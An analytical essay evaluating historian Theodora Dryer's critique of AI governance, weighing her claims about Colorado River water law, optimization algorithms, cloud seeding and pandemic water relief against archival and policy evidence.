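# Theodora Dryer's environmental and political critique of AI governance

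## Who Theodora Dryer is and what the critique claims

Theodora Dryer is a historian of data and computing who studies how governments and companies use algorithms to manage water, land and climate. Much work on AI governance (the laws, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI) starts with a finished system and asks whether it discriminates, leaks private data or gives dangerous advice. Dryer starts instead with the rivers, mines and farmland that a data system draws on, and the people who lost control of them. Dryer contends that nobody can govern AI well while treating water, energy, land and colonial history as side issues. The evidence for this comes from archives, policy documents and other people's measurements, and some of these sources are more reliable than others.

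### Career and public statements

Dryer earned a bachelor's degree at St. John's College in Santa Fe in 2007, a master's in the history and philosophy of science at Leeds in 2009, and a doctorate in history at the University of California, San Diego in 2019. Much of Dryer's later work builds on the dissertation, *Designing Certainty*, a history of the confidence interval, a statistical tool that the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman designed in Warsaw in the 1920s.

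A statistician who cannot measure a whole population takes a sample and reports a range for the average. For n measurements with average x̄ and standard deviation s (a measure of their spread), the range runs from x̄ − t·s/√n to x̄ + t·s/√n. The multiplier t comes from a table and grows with the confidence level, which the statistician chooses in advance and often sets at 95%. Dryer retells an American classroom exercise from the 1970s in which twelve students each drew nine values from one population and plotted their ranges. At 95% confidence, about 95 in 100 such ranges contain the true average, so in a class of twelve usually all of them do, or all but one. The 95% is how often the method succeeds over many uses, not the probability that one particular student's range contains the true average. Dryer follows the philosopher Ian Hacking in noting how often people confuse the two.

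Dryer's historical argument centers on the word "confidence", which had both a mathematical use (putting bounds on error) and a social one (winning trust for the numbers and for whoever held them). Dryer uses more than 20 archives and special collections to trace the technique from sugar beet fields through wartime bombing to weather control over Navajo and Hopi land. Dryer concludes that algorithmic computing is a way of governing by numbers that grew out of efforts to manage war, colonialism, drought and economic expansion, and that it took shape between the world wars, before the electronic digital computer. Dryer calls the land and communities that such calculation changes "computing landscapes".

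Dryer then became a postdoctoral associate at the AI Now Institute, a center for research on the social effects of AI that was then at New York University, according to a fellowship profile. In a 2020 talk at the American Physical Society, *AI and its Computing Landscapes*, given under the AI Now affiliation, Dryer applied the dissertation's vocabulary to current technology. Dryer argued that AI depends on computing landscapes for its data, and that the people with access to water data are increasingly not the people most at risk from climate change.

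In February 2021 the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament held a webinar, *A Digital and Green Transition* (2021), on whether AI would help or hinder a Green New Deal. The AI Now Institute published a text with the same title that April. In September the magazine Logic published Dryer's essay "Big Data Stream", on the algorithms that divide up the Colorado River. Dryer then edited *Water Justice and Technology*, a report by Anson, Ballestero and colleagues (2022) on pandemic relief policy for water. Dryer identified in the report as a "settler scholar", a phrase meant to make Dryer's own position clear to readers.

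By September 2022, Dryer was research lead for climate and water at AI Now and a research assistant professor at New York University's engineering school, according to the podcast episode *Water Justice & Technology Ep 2* (Goldsmith and Dornan, 2022). The radio station KUNM carried the same episode but listed her as a research professor and as creative director of the Water Justice and Technology Studio, which publishes art, essays and policy work on data and technology related to water.

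Four publications followed in 2023. An article in the history of science journal *Osiris* introduced "settler computing", Dryer's name for data and algorithms that formalize settlers' taking of Indigenous resources. *Critical Carbon Computing* (2023), a summer issue of the online magazine Branch, carried guides by a collective that Dryer founded. Dryer co-wrote three of the guides but had no part in the two on carbon accounting and labor. In *Relief Remix*, Dryer and Salomón (2023) attacked the official use of "relief" as double-speak. *No AI for the Colorado River* (2023), published in October, described the river's legal regime as a form of "colonial datafication".

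The longest general statement of the critique is *Your Artificial Future is Repulsive* (2024), an essay dated 8 May 2024 for the Social Science Research Council, an American research organization. It is also the latest dated statement by Dryer found. The only source found from 2025 is a Water Studio fundraising page that does not name Dryer, and none was found from 2026. According to two undated profiles, the Social Science Research Council's *Theodora Dryer* and Truthout's page of the same name, Dryer teaches on technology and environmental justice at New York University. The council's profile also lists Dryer as the studio's director. Neither profile establishes which posts Dryer holds now.

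### The working vocabulary

Settler colonialism is colonial rule in which newcomers stay, take land and water, and displace the people already there. Dryer's recurring example is the Colorado River Basin. The Navajo, Hopi, Zuni, Ute and dozens of other nations had lived along the river for centuries when Anglo settlers began seizing its land and water in the 1820s, as Dryer recounts in Logic. Dryer treats settler colonialism there as ongoing because the settlers' descendants and institutions remain.

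Extraction means taking resources, labor or data from a place for the profit of people elsewhere. An example is a lithium mine on Indigenous land that supplies batteries for distant car buyers. Dryer extends the term to information. For instance, a record of how much rain falls on a valley can be worth money to a company that has never dealt with anyone living there.

The environmental justice movement opposes placing pollution and resource loss on racial minorities, Indigenous peoples and the poor. One of its founding documents is a 1987 report by the United Church of Christ's Commission for Racial Justice, *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States*, which presented evidence that racial minorities were disproportionately exposed to hazardous waste. Dryer credits the report with helping to coin the term "environmental racism".

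The central term of the 2024 essay is "artifice", Dryer's own word for data, stories and technologies that hide who gains and who is harmed. Net zero, a state in which removals or offsets balance the greenhouse gases still emitted, can be an artifice in this sense. A company that keeps burning fuel and buys offsets may report a balanced total that does not identify the people who live beside its plant.

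Dryer develops the idea through carbon accounting, commercial rainmaking in the American Southwest, and the environmental impact statement, the report that US law requires before major federal actions that significantly affect the environment. In 1976, for example, the federal Bureau of Land Management was preparing a statement on coal development in Colorado. According to a local representative whom Dryer quotes from a newspaper, the Bureau notified only the coal companies, which gave the "impact makers" a say but not the "impact getters", the citizens of seven counties. Dryer connects this to the sociologist Robert Bullard's argument that environmental racism puts the burden of proof on its victims. People who can already see the damage must assemble data to show that it exists, in a procedure that starts from the other side's draft.

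The opposite of artifice, Dryer writes, is "not necessarily truth, but clarity". So an accurate number can still be artifice if it directs attention away from whoever loses. This makes the concept useful for reading corporate climate reports but hard to test, because checking the arithmetic cannot refute a charge of artifice. Supporting the charge requires showing, case by case, who gained, who lost, and that the presentation hid this. In the 2024 essay, Dryer does this much more fully for rainmaking and impact statements than for AI.

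### Four claims

The critique reads as one continuous indictment, but it contains four claims that a reader can accept or reject separately.

Dryer argues that data systems retain the colonial and corporate purposes they were built for. On the Colorado River, federal surveyors counted water, land and people to help decide who could use the basin. Programmers later wrote the pursuit of profit into optimization algorithms, which find the best value of a stated goal within stated limits. Archives can support a claim like Dryer's, but a system's origins alone can't establish it. Confidence intervals, for example, were used in beet farming and bombing campaigns and now help doctors judge vaccines. Dryer needs to show that the old goal is still built into the current system, and does claim this about the Colorado, arguing that the optimization methods and the settler logic behind them still govern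 water for forty million people.

AI also consumes water, energy and minerals. In the 2024 essay, Dryer lists lithium, cobalt, copper, silicon and water among the materials behind AI and smartphones, and writes that AI "undeniably" worsens climate change, citing other scholars in a footnote. Dryer gives no figure for the water or electricity that any AI system uses, so estimating the size of the effect requires other people's measurements. Those measurements, such as water meter readings at a data center, don't depend on any view of colonial history.

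Dryer also criticizes "AI for climate", the view that AI is an important tool for cutting emissions or coping with climate change. Dryer argues that it diverts money and authority toward technology companies, and the introduction to the 2022 water report makes this charge about pandemic relief funds. In Branch's *Computing Net Zero*, Cindy Lin, Dryer and Johannah Rodgers quote Dryer's remark that net zero is a goal and "not a theory of change", because it sets an end point but leaves open who acts, by what means and who bears the burden. The collective's joint introduction, written by Dryer and seven others, is milder than Dryer's solo work, such as *No AI for the Colorado River*. It calls partnerships that redirect machine learning toward climate mitigation "important avenues", and aims to widen such proposals to include labor, resources and justice. These concessions are the group's rather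 than Dryer's alone, and the other members do not necessarily share Dryer's refusals.

Lastly, Dryer claims that affected peoples should hold decision power. In Logic, she ties this to Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to control data about themselves, their lands and their resources. This is a claim about who ought to decide, so no measurement could prove it. It also requires more than consultation, because a council that can only comment on a water model doesn't choose the model's goal. The claim doesn't depend on the other three. Someone who thinks AI uses little water and helps the climate a good deal could still hold that the Navajo Nation should decide what happens to Navajo water.

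### AI as a label, and the charge against its critics

In the 2024 essay, Dryer treats "artificial intelligence" as a misleading name. Dryer calls the label "amorphous" and the usual definition, computer systems that work without human intelligence, a mythology and a scam. The systems behind the label draw on human labor, water and other natural resources. Dryer asserts a consensus on this but cites no survey or body of opinion as evidence.

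Dryer's account of what AI is made from is reasonable and fairly easy to check. People write, label and rate the material that developers use to train models, and data centers use electricity and often water. But the account does not settle how capable the systems are. A system could depend on thousands of underpaid workers and a drained aquifer and still solve a problem that no expert can. Dryer also writes that AI is "not superhuman". If that is a claim about performance, it needs test results to support it. The essay has none, and it dates from May 2024, several generations of models ago.

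Dryer also criticizes fellow researchers in what the essay calls the critical tech and critical AI fields, which study the harms of technology. Dryer accuses them of borrowing the language of climate and water justice while avoiding the subjects of imperialism and settler colonialism. They then, in Dryer's account, offer algorithmic audits, which are structured checks of a system for error or bias, as remedies for vaguely defined environmental problems. Dryer writes that this "critique industry" contributes to the development of the AI it claims to criticize. The reasoning seems to be that auditors take a system's existence for granted and turn objections to it into proposals for fixing it, while gaining grants, platforms and status. Dryer applies the criticism to the essay too, conceding that field reviews can also be artifice.

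The charge is plausible as an account of incentives, but the evidence for it is thin. Dryer identifies no audit that helped a system expand, and an audit can just as well give a government a reason to cancel one. The charge is also in some tension with Dryer's praise of the Commission for Racial Justice for using a statistical study to fight hazardous waste. Perhaps the difference is that the commission used its numbers to demand a change in policy, while an auditor may only be asking for a better model. That would be an argument against only some audits, and Dryer would have to say which ones.

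Dryer does not discuss AI safety as a field, alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or the risk that AI causes a catastrophe in the dissertation's account of its argument, the *Logic* essay, the 2023 guides or the 2024 essay. No statement on these topics has been found elsewhere. Dryer's attack on the "critique industry" names critical tech and critical AI as its fields, so it isn't evidence of a position on AI safety. It is unknown whether Dryer thinks catastrophic risk from AI is real, exaggerated or a distraction.

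## Historical evidence from Colorado River water and cloud seeding

Dryer's claim that data systems continue to serve the purposes they were built for depends mostly on two histories from the American Southwest. One is the division of the Colorado River, where surveys and later computer programs helped decide who got water. The other is cloud seeding, in which companies sold farmers and tribal governments the promise of extra rain. Both histories draw on real archival finds, but some of Dryer's dates, legal claims and scientific conclusions conflict with other sources.

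### Surveys and water law

The Logic essay "Big Data Stream" begins with the federal surveys of the basin's water, land and people. The US Geological Survey measured river flow in acre-feet per year (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot, about 1,233 cubic meters). Agencies such as the Bureau of Reclamation, which builds federal dams, used the results.

Dryer's dissertation quotes an 1873 report on Ute, Paiute and Shoshone communities by the geologist John Wesley Powell and a fellow commissioner, G.W. Ingalls, who had consulted these communities about "the propriety of their removal to reservations". The commissioners found that settlers' hostility had driven many people into the mountains. Powell, who later directed the survey of the region's rivers, also gathered information for removing its people. Dryer attributes the report to Powell's Geological Survey, but Congress did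 not create that agency until 1879. The report came from the Bureau of Indian Affairs, so Powell's career, rather than a single agency's program, links the river survey to the removal work.

The legal doctrine of prior appropriation gives the earliest water user first claim. If one farm began taking 50 acre-feet in 1880 and its neighbor began in 1900, the older farm takes its full 50 in a dry year before the neighbor gets any. In *Working (around/within/against) prior appropriation*, Cantor, Bui and colleagues share Dryer's view that the doctrine depends on settler colonial assumptions. Yet a rule that favors the earliest user should benefit peoples who had used the river for centuries, and Dryer concedes that in theory it might have.

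In 1908 the Supreme Court strengthened tribes' claims to water in *Winters v. United States*, which upheld the water rights of the Fort Belknap reservation against encroaching settlers. Under *Winters*, the government reserves water for a reservation when it creates one, even if nobody there has used the water yet. Dryer argues that settlers got around this through "beneficial use", which in Dryer's description awards disputed water to whoever plans a vaguely defined beneficial purpose, usually profit for developers and energy companies. In western water law, the phrase more often means that an appropriator gains and keeps a right only by putting the water to use, but both versions favor people who can afford canals and pumps.

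Officials could also ignore *Winters*. According to The Brooklyn Rail (2018), the Bureau of Indian Affairs still followed prior appropriation in Arizona more than a decade after the ruling and favored settlers over the O'odham. This fits Dryer's account of the law, but officials were denying tribes water long before anyone wrote software to manage it, so algorithms can at most have continued the practice or made it harder to see.

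The other doctrine in Dryer's account, equitable apportionment, divides a river among states. The main division of the Colorado came by agreement, in the Colorado River Compact of 1922. Walker (2025), in an overview for the Native American Rights Fund, explains that the compact allotted 7.5 million acre-feet a year to each half of the basin, based on unusually high flows. A 1944 treaty guaranteed Mexico another 1.5 million, bringing the total to 16.5 million, but Walker's figures imply an average supply of about 12.8 million. None of the basin's thirty tribes took part in the 1922 negotiations.

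The Colorado River Compact is probably the best evidence for Dryer's view that water law and water data formed together. Without any algorithm, a poor estimate became a set of legal entitlements that people still dispute a century later.

### From economic tables to the Central Utah Project

Dryer then turns to input-output economics, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed. Analysts fill in a table of what each industry uses and produces, without setting a goal for the economy. If cattle need hay and hay needs water, they can use the table to work out how much water an extra $1,000 of beef requires.

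Linear programming finds the highest or lowest value of a total, such as profit or cost, when the total and all the limits are weighted sums. The Pentagon funded work on the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve such problems, to allocate military resources. Dryer writes in Logic that researchers began applying these methods to the Colorado River in the 1950s, and that within a decade the methods dominated water modeling there. Analysts at universities such as the University of Arizona put federal survey data on punch cards and wrote programs that divided water to maximize profit.

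Dryer's main case is the Central Utah Project, a large Bureau of Reclamation water plan. In proposals from the 1960s, researchers represented Utah as a square containing eight to ten smaller squares and calculated how much water to send to the farm plots in each. The grid did not show whose land it covered or who held the water rights.

In the abstract of *Settler Computing* (2023), Dryer argues that water law and water algorithms were "coconstitutive", meaning each helped form the other. Dryer writes that as developers took water and land from the Ute Indian Tribe of the Uintah and Ouray Reservation, linear optimization frameworks encoded the taking.

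The abstract dates the project's enactment to 1956, and the *Logic* essay dates the grid proposals to the 1960s, so the programs may only have filled in the details of a taking that Congress had already set in motion. They would still be part of that taking. But the stronger claim, that code also shaped law, requires a case in which a model's output changed what a statute, contract or court gave the Utes, and neither the *Logic* essay nor the abstract includes one.

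### A small example of what "encoding" means

The following numbers are invented. A river supplies 100 acre-feet. Farm A earns $50 per acre-foot and can use up to 80. A reservation farm earns $30 and can use up to 60. Writing a for Farm A's water and r for the reservation's, the profit-maximizing program is:

maximize 50a + 30r, subject to a + r ≤ 100, 0 ≤ a ≤ 80 and 0 ≤ r ≤ 60.

Farm A earns more from each acre-foot, so it gets all 80 it can use and the reservation gets the remaining 20. If the reservation has a legal right to 60, that right becomes another limit in the program, r ≥ 60, and Farm A gets 40 while the reservation gets 60.

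| Rule | Farm A's water | Reservation's water | Farm A earns | Reservation earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize profit | 80 | 20 | $4,000 | $600 | $4,600 |
| Maximize profit, with 60 guaranteed to the reservation | 40 | 60 | $2,000 | $1,800 | $3,800 |
| Same guarantee, but the reservation leases 40 to Farm A at $40 each | 80 | 20 | $2,400 | $2,200 | $4,600 |
| Give each farm the same share of what it can use | about 57 | about 43 | about $2,857 | about $1,286 | about $4,143 |

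Leaving out one line takes 40 acre-feet from the reservation, but the printed answer doesn't show the loss, so the plan just looks efficient. This supports Dryer's claim that law and code are joined.

Under the lease, the water goes to the same places as in the first plan, but the reservation earns $2,200 instead of $600. So efficiency doesn't justify ignoring the reservation's water right, since Farm A could pay for the water.

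The example also supports an objection to Dryer, which is that linear programming doesn't require maximizing settlers' profits. A planner can use the same method to protect the reservation by adding the limit, or to share a shortage evenly by changing the goal.

For Dryer, what matters is who chooses the goal, the data and the limits. In Logic, Dryer calls for Native power over water decisions, as students did in a 1976 impact statement, and for Indigenous control of the data behind those decisions. The example shows why control of the data matters as much as control of the goal. The reservation may earn only $30 per acre-foot because nobody built it a good canal; Walker notes that tribes have often lacked the money and infrastructure to use their water. If both farms fall inside one square of the Utah grid, there is no separate r to protect.

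Even the 60 acre-feet comes from a measurement. In *Arizona v. California* (1963), the Supreme Court based a tribe's reserved water right on how much land it could practicably irrigate. If the reservation has 15 such acres and each needs 4 acre-feet, its right is 60 acre-feet. If a surveyor counts only 10 acres, the right falls to 40 acre-feet.

I think this answer is right, but it moves the fault from the mathematics to the institutions that use it. It supports letting tribes write or veto the program, but Dryer wants to abandon the optimization framework altogether. That would take a further argument, perhaps that some uses of a river should never enter a calculation of profit.

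The example also can't show that optimization does harm now, and neither can the programs' origins. Dryer holds that the algorithms still control the river's water, but in Walker's account compacts, statutes, court decrees and a treaty set the quantities. The 2007 shortage guidelines, written to expire in 2026, reduced deliveries when Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, fell below 1,075 feet. They applied a threshold rather than searching for maximum profit. Planners may well use optimization in their studies, but to show that it causes harm, Dryer would need to identify a program in use and trace its effect on someone's water. The hardship itself isn't in doubt, as Walker reports that many people in tribal communities still lack running water. Walker attributes the unused rights to legal, funding and infrastructure barriers.

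### The tribes' share and the Navajo ruling

In "No AI for the Colorado River", Dryer writes that the "Law of the River" mandates that tribes "collectively own 30%" of the water. The number is too high, and "mandates" is wrong. Walker puts the recognized rights of 22 tribes at about 3.2 million acre-feet a year, roughly 25% of the average supply, and Water Politics also gives about 25%.

No rule sets a collective tribal share of the river. The "Law of the River" is a collection of agreements, statutes and rulings, and tribes establish their rights individually, through courts or settlements. The 1922 compact's only provision on tribes is that nothing in it affects the United States' obligations to them. Twelve tribes still have unresolved claims, so the total tribal share could reach 30%. At Walker's level of supply, that would take about 640,000 more acre-feet. A drier river would also raise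 the percentage without giving any tribe more water.

Dryer's other legal claim, made in the 2024 essay, is that the Supreme Court undermined the Navajo Nation's *Winters* rights in *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (June 2023) "by claiming confusion about their water counts". The Nation had sued some twenty years earlier to make the federal government plan how to get water to its 17-million-acre reservation.

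In a five-to-four decision written by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, the Court held that the 1868 treaty reserved water for the reservation but did not require the United States to take active steps to secure it. The Nation kept its water right but did not get the help it had requested to make that right usable. The decision did not rest on uncertainty about quantities, which matters more in Justice Neil Gorsuch's dissent. The dissent described the Nation as asking the government to identify the water rights it holds on the Nation's behalf.

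Dryer's broader complaint is still persuasive, because a tribe can't easily defend an amount of water that nobody has determined. The ruling left the Nation to try to get that amount determined through litigation or a settlement that needs Congress's approval.

### Selling rain to the Navajo Nation

Some clouds hold water that stays liquid below its freezing point. Cloud seeders add tiny particles, usually silver iodide, so the water can freeze onto them and grow heavy enough to fall. After the Second World War, American companies sold this service, using surplus military equipment. Dryer treats the trade as a case of artifice.

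In the 2024 essay, Dryer writes that the Precipitation Control Company of Arizona collected money from the Navajo Tribal Council in 1952, and that the council refused a second season in 1953, declaring, "It only rains over white men." The essay cites a newspaper column, *Council tries seeding clouds for rain* (Donovan, 2014), which gives a different account. In the column, the council hired the company in June 1950 for $2,500. On July 11, after two weeks of flights, it voted 31 to 28 to pay $7,500 for three more months. Rain came, but the yearly monsoon had also begun. Most members doubted the seeding had helped, and in later years the council dropped it.

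Dryer's dissertation supports the earlier date. It quotes a nearly identical remark, "Rain fell only over white men", from a Tucson newspaper of July 12, 1950, the day after the council voted to continue. So the words seem to come from critics of the program rather than from a council refusing it. The council may have refused later, which would fit Donovan's account, but neither source documents a vote in 1953. The dissertation also states that after a refusal the company obtained federal rehabilitation money meant for the Navajo and Hopi. This is a serious charge, and Dryer cites no record for it.

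The corrected story is less tidy because Navajo leaders disagreed about cloud seeding. Council member Howard Gorman backed it so keenly that people nicknamed him "rain boy", and in 1964 he was urging the council to try it again. A skeptical colleague joked that the pilots should drop receipts from their planes whenever they thought they had made rain. The council had no way to check what it was paying for. Dryer's claim of exclusion also has some support. No Navajo or Hopi representative attended a July 1950 meeting in Phoenix on rainfall research, where the water managers present represented an association that had spent over $120,000 on seeding since 1947.

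### What the statisticians found

To check whether cloud seeding works, researchers must estimate how much rain would have fallen without it. Jerzy Neyman, who had designed the confidence interval, took up the problem at Berkeley with Elizabeth Scott under a state contract in 1952. They compared rain gauges in seeded "target" areas with gauges in unseeded "control" areas. As a hypothetical example, if a target area normally gets 1.2 times as much rain as its control, and the control gets 10 inches, the target should get 12. A reading of 12.6 would suggest a 5% gain. But pilots who pick promising clouds tend to seed storms that were about to rain anyway, so the Berkeley group wanted to select storms for seeding at random.

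The early results were discouraging. For seeding in Manitoba and Saskatchewan in 1953 and 1954, the analyst Warren Godson estimated a 14.1% decrease in rain, with a 95% range from a 0.2% to a 24.6% decrease. Dryer takes this to mean no appreciable difference between seeded and unseeded clouds, but the entire range is a decrease, which suggests less rain. Even so, this is weak evidence because nobody had randomized the seeding. Neyman and Scott left the project in Santa Barbara, California, in 1959, writing that the experiment needed a new design. A later analysis of 212 experimental days in Arizona found an apparent 73% loss of rain, and Dryer reports that Neyman doubted the randomization there as well.

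Dryer writes in the 2024 essay that by the early 1960s, statisticians widely agreed that they had no evidence of a significant change in precipitation. The essay also describes seeding as "empirically and quantitatively proven" to be an artificial promise. The lack of evidence doesn't prove that, as a passage from Neyman quoted in Dryer's dissertation shows. In 1977 Neyman asked how likely an experiment of 100 or 200 trials would be to detect a real 20% change in rain, and warned that the experiment would be a poor one if the chance was only 0.1 or 0.2. Such an experiment would miss the change eight or nine times out of ten.

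The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, reviewed later research in *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024). GAO found that better radar and sensors have made some studies precise enough to show that seeding may work under certain conditions. Estimates of the added precipitation ranged from 0 to 20%, according to a passage from the review quoted by Gizmodo. Even the highest estimate is about the size of effect that Neyman worried about missing. In some studies the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero, according to The National (2025), and GAO was unsure how much extra rain or snow becomes usable water. Karen Howard, who directed the review, told the Arizona Daily Star that "we have no estimate" of what seeding could add to the Colorado River Basin.

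Dryer is wrong to claim that science has proved cloud seeding useless, but has good reason to doubt it as a remedy for the Colorado River's shortage. The dissertation is closer to the evidence than the later essay because it accepts that some seeded clouds produced more rain, while arguing that farming communities gained little from it.

Companies still sell cloud seeding more than seventy years after the Navajo council's vote. Deseret News (2026) described one, Rainmaker, that seeds clouds with drones and hopes to ease the West's water crisis. E&E News reported in *NOAA must ramp up oversight of weather modification, GAO says* that agencies in nine states were spending or planning to spend at least $20 million on seeding. The same article quoted GAO's estimate that over half of weather modifiers' reports to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) likely contain errors.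 People who pay for seeding still have trouble finding out what it produced, and GAO concluded in *Weather Modification* (2026) that NOAA was not giving the public complete and useful information.

Dryer also calls artificial rain "a central experiment in the evolution of artificial intelligence". The dissertation shows that the Berkeley group sent rainfall data to an early IBM computer in the 1950s, and that analysts later tested seeding methods with computer simulations. This makes cloud seeding part of the history of statistical computing, but it doesn't show that AI would have developed differently without cloud seeding.

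## Policy evidence against AI as a water and climate remedy

In the 1950s, rainmakers sold farmers and tribal governments a technical answer to drought. Dryer sees a similar pattern in the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments spent trillions of dollars on relief while companies offered to manage water with AI. The 2022 water report by Anson and colleagues draws its evidence for the pandemic case from laws, bills and official guidance. The AI Now Institute published the report with the Center for Interdisciplinary Environmental Justice, an activist research group that also contributed a chapter.

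Dryer edited the collection and wrote the introduction, which includes the survey of relief policies and the main argument about AI. Twelve people wrote the rest, mostly about particular places. J.T. Roane, for instance, wrote about segregation-era wells that spread typhoid among Black residents of coastal Georgia, and Dean Chahim wrote about drains in Mexico City that leave poor districts to flood.

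### What the survey found

Dryer examined policies that governments had adopted or proposed since March 2020. The two largest American packages were the CARES Act of 2020, at $2.2 trillion, and the American Rescue Plan of 2021, at $1.9 trillion. Dryer found that most of the policies neglected water justice, by which Dryer means clean water for everyone, repair of past harm and people's control over their own water. According to Dryer, officials also failed to consult Indigenous and local governments adequately while moving relief money quickly into technology.

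The most detailed example is the Clean Economy Jobs and Innovation Act, an energy bill in the House of Representatives. By Dryer's count, "race" appears fewer than twenty times in the bill and "efficiency" more than 280 times. The provisions on racial groups and tribes mostly require agencies to collect data about them and give these groups no authority over the money.

Many governments helped people with their water bills. California set up a program to relieve household water debt, though Dryer objects that the application was hard for people who didn't speak English or who lacked immigration papers or a computer. Dryer cites an International Monetary Fund survey in which the thirty countries that prioritized water relied on subsidies, tax exemptions and sometimes free water. Dryer criticizes this kind of relief for continuing to treat water as a commodity, but its use also weakens the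 claim that relief mostly meant technology, since water bill subsidies don't fund software.

### How relief becomes technology spending

Dryer's explanation starts with the declaration of a crisis, which officials define as lost revenue, inefficiency or a shortage of workers and supplies. The urgency lets them skip consultation and normal procedure. Relief then means restoring efficiency, which technology companies already sell, and a budget line for "research and development" is vague enough to cover their products. The money goes to software and data systems, while the water rights, pipes and institutions that produced unequal access remain unchanged, so the same people run short in the next emergency.

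This is plausible even without a conspiracy, because a company only needs to have a finished product when an official has a deadline. But each of Dryer's three main cases shows only part of the process.

Flint, Michigan, where lead had contaminated the drinking water, received $94.7 million from the American Rescue Plan. The city had not spent the money when the report came out in January 2022, and Dryer blames the outdated compliance rules that local leaders had to work through. Relief failed to reach people in this case, but no technology company took the money.

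Dryer writes that one in three homes on the Navajo Nation had no access to safe water, and that failures to distribute relief led to deaths. American Indian magazine's *Colorado River Drought* reports that more than 30% of homes there lack running water, and attributes this to slow legal proceedings over water rights. Some residents drive for hours to fill containers at pumping stations.

Technology did help bring some relief to the Nation, however. Dryer's footnotes describe a project that used $5.2 million of CARES Act money to increase access to water. Health workers and their partners used mapping software to find where people needed water, and others distributed "the suitcase", a box holding a pump, a filter and an expansion tank. Dryer accepts that these tools helped during the pandemic but says they did not remove the underlying inequality.

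The clearest case of public money going to AI is a $2.8 million award in September 2020 from Sustainable Development Technology Canada, a public funding body, to Pani Energy. The company was developing cloud-based AI to optimize desalination and other water processes. Dryer uses the award to argue that funding for AI and cloud technology "drastically outweighs" funding for local governments and communities. The report's own figures don't support this. Flint's package alone was more than thirty times as large as the Pani award, and a footnote cites nearly $70 million in New York for poor households' water bills. These sums don't prove the opposite either, because they come from different countries and programs, and Dryer would need totals for both kinds of spending to make the comparison.

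"Policy and Tech", one of the 2023 guides in Branch that Dryer co-wrote, provides better evidence. It reports that South Korea's New Deal committed nearly as much to information and communications technology (60 trillion won) as to green technology (70 trillion won), but it does not give AI's share.

### Why software cannot repair exclusion

In the introduction, Dryer defines water "technology" to include pipes, laws and the power to make decisions. An automated decision system, software that makes or recommends decisions from data, is only the newest part. Dryer argues that such a system can't fix infrastructure built to take or poison water, because it depends on that infrastructure for its data and works toward the goals its owners set.

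Suppose, with invented numbers, that a utility serves 900 homes and that 300 more nearby aren't connected. It pumps 100,000 gallons a day and loses 20,000 to leaks. An AI system halves the leaks, so the utility now delivers 90,000 gallons instead of 80,000. The 300 unconnected homes still get no water. Because they have no meters, they don't appear in the data, and the utility can truthfully report success.

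But the saved 10,000 gallons would give each of those homes about 33 gallons a day if someone laid a pipe. Software can't make that decision, but it can lower the cost of carrying it out. It can also help with repairs. In Flint, the researchers Jacob Abernethy and Eric Schwartz built a machine learning model that predicted which homes had lead pipes. After a contractor stopped using the model in 2018, crews dug up many more yards without finding lead. So Dryer is right that an automated system can't undo exclusion by itself, but wrong if the claim is that AI can't contribute to repair.

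### Limits of the method

Dryer calls the survey "brief" and says the report is not comprehensive. Even so, the main finding is about "a majority" of cases, and Dryer does not say how many cases there were or how they were chosen. The survey mixes laws with bills, agency guidance and think-tank advice. It includes a New York law from 2019, before the pandemic, and takes a figure of about $400 billion for technology from Joe Biden's campaign website.

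The Clean Economy bill, which Dryer calls a "major legislative order", never became law and so funded nothing. Dryer also writes that the American Rescue Plan is widely known as "the technology modernization fund". That fund is a separate program for upgrading federal computer systems, and it received about $1 billion of the plan's $1.9 trillion.

The count of the word "efficiency" is also weak evidence, because an energy bill will mention it often. Dryer notes that the term relates partly to building codes. Better insulation can lower a poor family's heating bill. It would be more useful to record how much money each provision offered, who could receive it and who decided.

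The survey is more reliable on what officials left out, because anyone can check this in the policy text. For example, a bill may require an agency to collect data about tribes but give tribes no vote on the spending. But policy documents can't establish how well an AI tool works or what a government would otherwise have done with the money. Canada might have spent Pani's $2.8 million on rural wells or on another company.

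Dryer suggests an alternative remedy, citing an Indigenous Environmental Network estimate that Indigenous resistance has stopped or delayed greenhouse gas pollution equal to at least a quarter of annual US and Canadian emissions. If that is even roughly right, protecting these movements would be a serious climate policy. But the network is part of the resistance, and a delayed pipeline may still open later.

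### Net zero and the models behind it

The Critical Carbon Computing Collective, which published the 2023 guides, extended the criticism from water to climate. Its members ask whether measuring emissions leads to substantial cuts, and whether a narrow focus on carbon pushes aside other environmental and social problems.

In "Computing Net Zero", Lin, Dryer and Rodgers argue that a balanced total can hide large differences in what companies do. One company might emit 100 tons of carbon dioxide and buy 100 tons of offsets, while another cuts its emissions from 100 tons to 5 and removes the last 5 from the air. Both report net zero, which helps explain Dryer's remark that net zero is a benchmark and not a theory of change. The objection is not a reason to drop the target, but it does apply to companies that present the target as a plan.

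The guide also draws on Lin's research in Indonesia, where many people use Google Earth Engine, a free service for analyzing satellite images. Lin found that public research institutions there now have to provide the same services with far fewer resources. This is closer to what the 2022 survey lacked, because it identifies public institutions that a technology company put under pressure.

"Policy and Tech" describes how climate modelers could make the 1.5 and 2°C targets look reachable only by assuming that people would remove huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. According to the guide, growing plants, burning them and capturing the carbon would take an area the size of India. Policymakers mostly missed this assumption and heard that the targets were possible. The guide still calls models "invaluable", so its criticism is about hidden assumptions and who gets to question them.

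### The case for AI on the Colorado River

In "No AI for the Colorado River", Dryer contrasts a living, self-sustaining river with the "colonial datafication" of its law. Datafication means turning something into data that institutions can manage. The argument against AI seems to be that a new AI system would inherit both an overcommitted river and the exclusion of Indigenous governments.

Supporters of AI on the river mostly want better forecasts. Dam operators must decide how much water to release before they know how much will flow in. If the forecast is too high, they may release too much and have too little left for the summer. According to MSU Denver's *Can AI help save Colorado’s rivers?*, the state of Colorado still lacks a reliable way to forecast streamflow, which leaves communities vulnerable to sudden shortages. In 2023, a state water agency gave the engineer Mohammad Valipour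 a grant to develop an AI forecasting system.

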